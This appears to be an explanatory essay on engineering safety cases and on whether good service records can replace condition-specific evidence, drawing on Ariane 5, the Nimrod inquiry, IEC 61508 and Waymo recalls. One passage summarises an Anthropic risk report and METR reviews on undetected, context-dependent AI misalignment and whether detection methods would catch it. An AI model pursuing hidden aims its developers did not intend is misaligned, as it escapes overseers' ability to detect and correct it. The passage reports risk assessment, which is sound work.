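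The 99.9% benchmark score does not appear in the table. It could support other claims in a larger safety case, such as one about common conditions. A lower score after a software update would also be a sign to engineers that something had gone wrong.

The score supports the low-sun claim only with an extra premise, such as "the car fails no more often in low sun than on average". The score provides no evidence for that premise, and the engineers have reason to doubt it because they listed glare as a triggering condition in their hazard analysis.

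### AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from a University of York team, gives engineers detailed instructions for building the safety case of a learned component. The AMLAS method has six stages, which cover the scope of the safety claim, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment of the model. Paterson and colleagues give a more recent account of the method.

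The worked example is a car that must detect stop signs. Developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They then use that figure, the number of signs on the road and the camera's frame rate to derive requirements for the detector. It must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

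Developers then express the three requirements, which came from the hazard, as one benchmark score, and this is the score's first use in the safety case. The model must reach at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a common measure for object detectors that reflects missed objects, false detections and errors in location. Because one score can hide a trade-off between missed signs and false detections, Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that a model with this score also meets each requirement separately.

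The model must also maintain the score as conditions change. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and developers need data for every one that can occur. In the example, they found too few images with heavy rain, so they added artificial ones.

Under AMLAS, verification data should differ from training data by including extra cases that are realistic but likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. A team other than the developers should collect these cases with "an adversarial mindset". The resulting score measures performance on a deliberately hard test and does not estimate average performance on the road.

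The 0.90 threshold is illustrative, and Paterson and colleagues list defining precise metrics for safety requirements as an open problem. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models. Engineers need other guidance for the wider system, such as the York team's SACE method, which Lloyd's Register Foundation says covers the whole system within its environment.

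UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of a complete autonomous vehicle. The third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL explains that the standard prescribes topics the safety case must address, but the scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as necessary and "possibly not sufficient". Design teams must add items that matter in their own operational design domain, so a company whose cars face low sun would have to address it even if no list mentioned it.

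ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI in ordinary production vehicles. It addresses dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by, among other things, inadequate outputs from an AI system. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, but ISO notes that it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies parts of it to a learned object detector and, like AMLAS, ends with an assurance argument.

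### Hazards that nobody imagined

A list of triggering conditions includes only those someone has thought of. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis whose developers had used AMLAS. Clinical use revealed that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard missing from the developers' analysis. A benchmark that scored only the classification would have counted those cases as successes.

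Ordinary driving can reveal such hazards without anyone having to predict them, so it is valuable even to a company with an excellent hazard analysis. Suppose the braking system fails to brake for people carrying large mirrors, and one in every 100,000 encounters is with such a person. A random sample of 300,000 encounters would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Staged tests of the known triggering conditions would never include one, no matter how many the engineers ran.

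It also helps engineers estimate how much they have yet to discover. A formula by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

*chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of cases*

If engineers find eight triggering conditions that each occurred only once in 100,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter involves an unseen condition is about eight in 100,000. That is small compared with an overall limit of 0.2%, but if the system failed in every such encounter, it would fail 80 times as often from unseen conditions as from low sun on wet roads at its 0.1% limit. The estimate applies only to driving with the same mix of conditions, and it does not measure how much harm the unseen conditions could do.

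One encounter with a mirror shows engineers that a hazard exists, but they would need staged tests to learn how often the system fails and whether a repair works. Under ISO 21448, engineers both test known hazardous scenarios and explore more widely to find unknown ones.

This search continues after release. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online and offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements during operation, so that the system can switch to a backup or a safer mode. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Clinical use led the prostate team to revise its hazard analysis.

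For the braking system, the company could monitor the low-sun claim directly. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, four or more failures in 1,000 low-sun encounters would occur only about 2% of the time. That result would be a strong reason to suspend the service in low sun, but by then the car might have hit four people.

Late detections would give an earlier warning. Based on the track tests, the company should expect the camera to detect obstacles at less than 38 metres in about 1% of low-sun encounters, or about five in 500. If it sees 15, which would happen by chance only about 0.02% of the time, the road is probably harder for the camera than the test track.

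Monitoring is difficult mainly because a car may not record an obstacle it never detected, so someone has to compare its log with another sensor's data or review the video. Relying on monitoring also exposes the public to a hazard before the company finds it. The company can use monitoring to correct a safety case, but not to replace the evidence it needs before release.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

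On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and reached a hot-air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify such dangers.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the Nimrod's safety case was a missed opportunity to prevent the accident. The safety case left many hazards unresolved, and preparing it had become largely a paperwork exercise. The review traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

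A good overall record can therefore weaken a hazard analysis as well as replace it. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to search hard for ways it could catch fire. A team writing a safety case for low sun could likewise search less hard for hazards if its system has scored 99.9% on a benchmark.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but its value depends on what the reviewers examine. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes an assessor who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. Such an audit would catch a hazard left unresolved but could easily miss one that had been analysed badly, because the documents would all be in order.

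A company can make its safety case harder to misuse by stating in advance what would prove it wrong. In the low-sun safety case, the company could commit to withdrawing the claim after a certain number of late detections. It could also pay outside engineers to look for triggering conditions missing from the list, and publish how many they find.

Reviewers can also agree with a safety case's conclusion without accepting that the case provides assurance. *Risk Report* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Like a safety case, it makes a series of claims. One is that the company has considered the important ways harm could arise. Another is that the expected harm from undetected, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. Part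 of the argument relies on experience with earlier models.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

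Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the estimate mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. That makes the estimate a poor guide to later models, since the main reason for accepting it would not apply to a more capable one. Their review was also fairly light, as they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

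A second review, with much greater access to private data, was similarly divided about a different risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

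## Whether a good record can replace evidence about the condition

People who considered the Nimrod safe because it had flown for 30 years left their argument unstated, but companies sometimes make the same argument openly to regulators. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls examining one such argument for the NRC between 2008 and 2010. A US company and its partner argued that they should be able to use their software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

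This is a proven-in-use argument, which holds that a component is safe enough because it has a long record of service without dangerous failure. When a company uses such a record in place of tests in one operating condition, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The record is accurate and complete.
2. The system has not changed.
3. The condition occurred often enough in the record, or is no harder for the system than the conditions that did occur.
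4. People would have noticed failures in that condition.
5. Therefore, the system is safe enough in that condition.

The argument can be strong when all four premises hold. Suppose a fleet with the braking system has met 10 million obstacles without a failure, and 0.1% of those encounters were in low sun on wet roads. That makes 10,000 such cases, so by the rule of three the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Few companies could stage that many encounters on a test track. But any of the premises can be false even when the record looks perfect.

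### Testing the premises

Service records are often incomplete. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that some of the units a supplier has shipped may be in storage as spares. Users may not report failures with minor consequences, and a software glitch that disappears by itself is hard to reproduce. Backup equipment can also hide failures. If a car has both a camera and radar, and the radar detects an obstacle that the camera missed, the car stops and the company records a success. The record is accurate for the car, but the company could not use it to justify fitting the same camera to a model without radar.

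Missed failures weaken the statistics proportionally. If the company notices only one low-sun failure in ten, 10,000 cases without a noticed failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, not 0.03%. The company may well miss many low-sun failures, because a car may not log a pedestrian it never detected. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires perfect failure detection before anyone applies the standard formulas to a service record.

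Small changes to a system can matter when its use changes too. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, imagines a temperature sensor whose software has run for more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier must replace a discontinued chip and has excellent evidence that the new one executes the old instructions in the same way. A customer then installs the sensor in a plant that reaches extreme heat for a few hours every day. Earlier plants got that hot only when something went wrong, and the operators then shut them down.

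The new chips are more sensitive to harsh conditions and produce more error messages at once. After a few such bursts, the error log overflows and the software crashes. In the earlier plants, each shutdown had restarted the software before this could happen. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although its safety requirement allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The new plant was within the sensor's specification throughout. The case is invented, so it shows how a clean record can mislead, but not how often that happens.

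The premise about exposure can fail even when a company knows how common a condition is on the road. A fleet that stops work whenever the sun is low will have no low-sun cases in its record, however common low sun is in the area. The company therefore has to count the cases in its record.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in the new use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the record, because a tiny difference can be enough to cause failures. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Suppose the software receives one input an hour, and one in 10,000 of a new user's inputs is that combination. The old and new distributions differ by only 0.01%, but the software will fail about once every 10,000 hours, even if it previously ran for 100 million hours without a failure.

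Taken literally, this rule excludes almost every real record. Ladkin and Littlewood count everything an operating system receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input, and the same input hardly ever occurs twice.

A looser rule is possible, but it helps little unless engineers know how the system behaves in the conditions that have become more common. Without that knowledge, if two mixes of conditions are a total variation distance of 0.05 apart, the system's overall failure rates in them can differ by up to five percentage points, which is 50 times the braking system's limit of 0.1%.

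### What standards require of a service record

IEC 61508 assigns safety functions to one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Developers normally show compliance by following the standard's rules for design and testing. For a component that someone developed in another way, a proven-in-use argument is an alternative. 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), from an industry body, calls the requirements "very demanding" and lists the minimum evidence a user needs, including:

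- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones;
- recorded hours in use;
- records of firmware revisions;
- evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management;
- evidence that the application is "clearly comparable".

The list covers most of the argument's premises but doesn't specify how similar a comparable application has to be. According to Ladkin, the part of IEC 61508 on software requires only "sufficiently similar" use, and an assessor could have decided that the imaginary sensor's earlier use met that requirement. The standard also requires an analysis of any differences between the old and new operating environments. Analog Devices notes that the standard does not explain which differences might matter, and suggests temperature, clock speed, power supply and the spread of input values.

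The standards are more precise about the length of the record, and use the reasoning behind the rule of three but at different confidence levels. The table gives the hours needed to show a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, using figures from Analog Devices.

| Standard | Confidence | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (SIL 2) | 95% | 30 million |
| IEC 61508 (SIL 2) | 99% | 46 million |
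| ISO 26262 (cars) | 70% | 12 million |

The lower confidence level makes the car standard much easier to meet. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of running for 12 million hours without a failure, compared with 5% for 30 million hours. SIL 2 in IEC 61508 permits rates of up to one failure in a million hours, but the table uses the bottom of the SIL 2 range. Using the top would cut the requirement to 3 million hours.

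Even so, many companies may not be able to meet it. According to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, most of the experts discussing the issue thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2.

These hours are totals across all conditions. If 0.1% of the 12 million hours were in low sun on wet roads, the record contains 12,000 such hours. At the same 70% confidence, those hours show only that the failure rate in these conditions is below one in 10,000 hours, a bound 1,000 times the limit. A component can therefore meet the car standard's figure while its record provides little evidence about low sun on wet roads. The remaining evidence has to come from comparing the old and new uses. An example argument in the guidelines to ISO 26262 (ISO, 2012) accordingly includes an analysis of changes as well as target values.

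Aviation has no agreed number of hours. Under DO-178B, the guidance on airborne software that regulators used for many years, the most critical software had to meet 66 objectives, and "product service history" was one alternative way to meet some of them. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, explain that acceptance depended on six things:

- control over versions of the software;
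- effective problem reporting;
- the software's stability and maturity;
- the relevance of the environment in which it had operated;
- the length of service and actual error rates;
- the effect of any modifications.

A committee tried to set minimum periods of service for different levels of criticality but could not agree. Ferrell and Ferrell call the use of service history in practice "extremely problematic".

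The successor guidance, DO-178C, also accepts service history if an applicant can justify it. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, turned the criteria into questions for applicants and regulators. These cover differences in installation, operating modes, permitted input ranges and data arrival rates. If the new environment is more severe, the applicant may need extra endurance tests. Most routes through the questions end with the applicant discarding the service history, so Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a simpler method that assesses the system as a whole and sets a minimum period of service for each level of criticality.

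### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software and almost the same design as on Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart a countdown after a short hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, and the Board presumes that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

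The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 has a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The backup unit shut down, as the specification required after any such error, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later.

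The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. In response, the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause a failed conversion and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload down and partly because they believed these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

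Nobody tested the unit on that trajectory either. The supplier tested it rigorously for environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But in simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced both units with software models. The Board accepted that the engineers' reasons for doing so were technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

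The premise about exposure failed because Ariane 5's horizontal velocities had not occurred in the Ariane 4 record and were harder for the software to handle than those that had. The other premises seem to have held, since the software was almost unchanged and the Board's account gives no reason to think that Ariane 4 crews had overlooked failures. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because the number would have stayed within range on all of them. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5 would have exposed it.

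The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board attributes the loss to errors in specification and design that reviews and tests failed to catch. Ariane 5 is also a single case that people remember because it went wrong, so it does not show how often engineers reuse software in a new environment without trouble.

### Carrying evidence into a new environment

The Ariane engineers treated the old record as fully valid for the new rocket. The opposite policy, discarding all earlier evidence whenever the environment changes, can waste years of useful data. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) proposes an approach between the two, based on conservative Bayesian inference.

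Their example is a driverless car that has operated in one city in winter and will now operate there in summer, with the same software. The company wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. It starts with three beliefs:

- It is 80% confident that the failure rate in winter is at most one in 10,000.
- It is 80% confident of the same in summer.
- It is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

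The last belief is based on data about the environment. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. The method then finds the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim about summer while still fitting all three beliefs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they put confidence in the claim at 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. These figures are best read as a rough guide, because a direct calculation from the same assumptions gives lower confidence, 82.7% and 84.7%, and makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth closer to 160 summer ones.

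Winter evidence has a limit because one possibility is beyond its reach. The company's three beliefs are compatible with this set of probabilities:

| Car in winter | Car in summer | Probability before any driving |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 70% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 10% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 10% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 10% |

A long clean winter record is strong evidence that a car is safe in winter. But a car that is safe in winter and unsafe in summer would produce the same winter record as one that is safe in both. Even if the record proved that the car is safe in winter, the company could be only 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%, confident that it is safe in summer. The company would need evidence from summer driving to be more confident.

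The saving is therefore small if the company wants 95% confidence. Without a winter record, it would need about 1,730 clean summer scenarios. At the published exchange rate, 1,000 winter scenarios would reduce that number by 7%.

The result depends heavily on how sure the company is that the new environment is no worse. Zhao and colleagues introduced this approach in their study of driverless cars. They return to the company that needed 69 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose it has driven those miles in one city. The table shows how many more miles it must drive without a death to make the same claim in a second city.

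| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point requires the company to drive 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs more than twice as many miles in the second city as it drove in the first. It needs more miles despite having more evidence because it had strong grounds for its prior confidence about the first city, but has only the weaker belief that the second is no worse.

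A very long record in the first city can make the claim harder to support. If the cars drive for billions of miles without a death, the best explanation may be that the first city is exceptionally easy for them, which makes it more likely that the second city is harder. Zhao and colleagues show that, unless the company is certain that the second city is no worse, the number of miles it needs there eventually rises as the record in the first city grows.

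These calculations concern average failure rates and, like any average, can hide differences between specific conditions. For example, summer can have fewer adverse scenarios than winter overall but more evening showers that clear just before sunset.

### What a log leaves out

Such calculations also assume that the record is detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much it matters when a driving monitor's log does not separate false alarms from missed dangers. In their example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a strict accuracy target and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit on its total error rate.

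The missing detail does no harm until the monitor makes an error, because until then there is nothing to classify. Suppose the monitor makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions in a row. An assessor who knows what kind of error it was may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An assessor using the less detailed log would calculate that about a thousandth of that number is enough. No real log is anywhere near this long, and the accuracy targets are only illustrative, but the comparison shows that missing information can make a company look much closer to recovery than it is.

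Under one set of prior beliefs, no number of correct decisions is enough. The assessor might believe that the monitor's total error rate cannot be zero, but that a good monitor's errors could all be false alarms. If the monitor being assessed then misses a danger, it cannot be a good monitor of this kind, and the most cautious conclusion is that it is a bad one that has been lucky so far. With the less detailed log, the assessor would never face this possibility. Salako and Muhammad address the problem by repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the log and using the lowest confidence that results.

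Classifying errors can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and no collision occurs, nobody can observe whether one would have occurred without the braking. Engineers have to simulate that outcome, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account for mistakes in the simulation.

They also tested the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If an assessor doubts this assumption at all, confidence grows at first as the run of successes gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. A persistent condition, such as an afternoon without glare, can produce a long run of successes even when the system is unreliable.

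Their results apply only between major software updates or changes of environment. A company that has just entered a new city with new software has to allow for both changes as well as the gaps in its log.

### The case for and against substitution

A service record is most useful when engineers understand how a component can fail, the record covers a wide range of uses, and there is independent reason to believe the new condition is no harder. The hydraulic system that applies the car's brakes may meet all three requirements. It can fail through leaks, wear or a stuck valve, and sunlight has no plausible effect on any of these. A driver or a pressure sensor would detect a failure at once.

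In the fault tree, the brakes had a failure allowance of 0.01%. About 30,000 independent stops without a failure would support that figure by the rule of three, and the company could count stops made at noon or midnight. It would still need to consider rain, because water on the discs could reduce the brakes' grip. But repeating 30,000 stops in low sun to test the hydraulics would waste money.

Supporters of substitution can add that discarding a good record is also risky. Ordinary service can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for, such as the person with the mirror, and a less-used replacement component may contain new faults. The Ariane engineers had a sensible reason to leave working software alone, but they wrongly assumed it would also work on a different trajectory and didn't test it there.

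The main objection is that the argument depends mostly on the belief that a condition is "no harder", which the record cannot support. For the hydraulic system, that belief comes from knowing how brakes work. In the driverless car example, it came from data on adverse scenarios. Analysis that bears directly on one condition is itself evidence about that condition, so a record can replace some of the tests there, but never all of the evidence. Replacing those tests can still be worthwhile, because ruling out an effect of sunlight on a sealed valve takes engineers far less effort than staging thousands of encounters at sunset.

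Developers can be wrong about what affects a system. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals. The software had no function that needed a location, and the developer had deliberately avoided relying on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. This easy, direct test of the condition overturned a reasonable belief that years of operation with good GPS reception would not have challenged.

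A good record is the weakest substitute for direct evidence in the conditions people most often ask about. Companies usually ask whether a camera works in low sun, rather than at noon, because they have reason to think low sun is harder. That same reason undermines the premise they would need, that the camera performs no worse there. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, a company that starts with 90% confidence in its old environment, and is no more than 10% confident that the new one is no worse, gets no guaranteed confidence from any amount of earlier driving. Engineers who have already listed glare as a triggering condition would struggle to justify even that 10% for the camera.

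## Robotaxis as a test of the argument

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a much lower crash rate than human drivers. But its cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Regulators, school districts and the company have had to decide how much the overall record should count when a car fails in one of these conditions.

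### The IIHS comparison

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers. The researchers first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable, because federal rules made driverless companies report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside in a parking lot entrance, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported.

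The team read descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver. The team could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. They compared it with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

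| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

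The overall difference is too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The mix of cities doesn't explain it either, since Waymo's rate would still have been 67% lower if human drivers had split their miles between the four areas as Waymo did. The team also tended to count uncertain crashes against Waymo, and 39 of the 64 were only "maybe" cases. Without them, Waymo's rate would be about 88% lower than the human rate.

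The results for single cities are less certain. With only two crashes in Austin, the rate there could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate, so the 4% figure is almost no evidence about Austin. In San Francisco, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. In Arizona, the threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may exaggerate the difference in Phoenix.

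Rare kinds of crash are even harder to compare. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, and human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the study's data are consistent with the cars hitting cyclists anywhere from less than half to more than three times as often as people do. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would average only 1.1 in 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time.

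The study has even less data on operating conditions. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads and 26 in the dark, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by weather or light, so they could not calculate a crash rate for rain or darkness, let alone for low sun. They also warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies. A lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a service safe, they add, because the human figure includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In the IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president likewise restricts the finding to "a limited scale".

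### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's analysis, updated in September 2026, covers more than five times as many miles. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than an average human driver would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, the latter a difference of 841 crashes.

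The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, the human benchmark was about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three. Three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. A reduction of 85% would still be a very large improvement. Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, but the IIHS study also found a reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes.

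Part of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody on board, so it had no occupants to injure. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit if the empty car replaces one with a driver, but it isn't evidence of how well the software drives.

Both analyses also leave out places where the cars now operate. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but its analysis covers only five. An earlier version of the company's data page compared crash rates only on surface streets, and the IIHS study excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see a limitation in the cars driving only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

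### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that the car was in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

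The IIHS data end almost eight months before that release, so they could not have included this fault. A proven-in-use argument requires an unchanged system, and this update made driving worse around school buses, even though it may have improved driving elsewhere. The company's 50 million earlier miles were still accurate, but only as a record of past driving.

The Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes by January 2026, some of them after the recall, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine, according to Education Week (2026). In an earlier case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it "was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

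*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo car meeting a school bus in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

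Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and another car followed it. None of the six vehicles hit anyone.

This failure had a different immediate source from the one in the recall. The car had stopped and, as far as the account shows, was waiting for advice when a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the August software could not have prevented that. A hazard analysis of the whole system would have to include the assistant, just as a hazard analysis of a braking system has to include a dazzled driver. The Board has not yet determined the probable cause.

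Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars with human drivers, and the driverless car was the only one that stopped at first. One incident cannot show whether human drivers or driverless cars pass buses more often, especially since the Board chose it because a Waymo car was involved. But it does show that a human driver in the driverless car's place might not have waited either.

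In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports.

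Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the period after it was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed, 60% of the incidents would have come after the correction, even though the monthly number had fallen by two-thirds. The number of citations also depends on whether buses have cameras, whether someone acts on the recordings, and whether schools are open, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

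The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered is missing, so their failure rate is unknown. The 23 illegal passes in Austin would be a failure rate of 2.3% if there were 1,000 encounters and 0.023% if there were 100,000. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, but the filing gives no rate for human drivers or Waymo's cars. NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

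### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio in late April.

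In this encounter, the car would have passed a test of whether it can recognise floodwater, but it failed in what it did next. The encounter would not have appeared in the injury statistics either, because the car was empty and San Antonio is outside the five areas in Waymo's analysis.

Waymo restricted the service the same day. It changed the cars' maps and weather rules to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood, then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a lasting fix. A month later another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. By 21 May the company had halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

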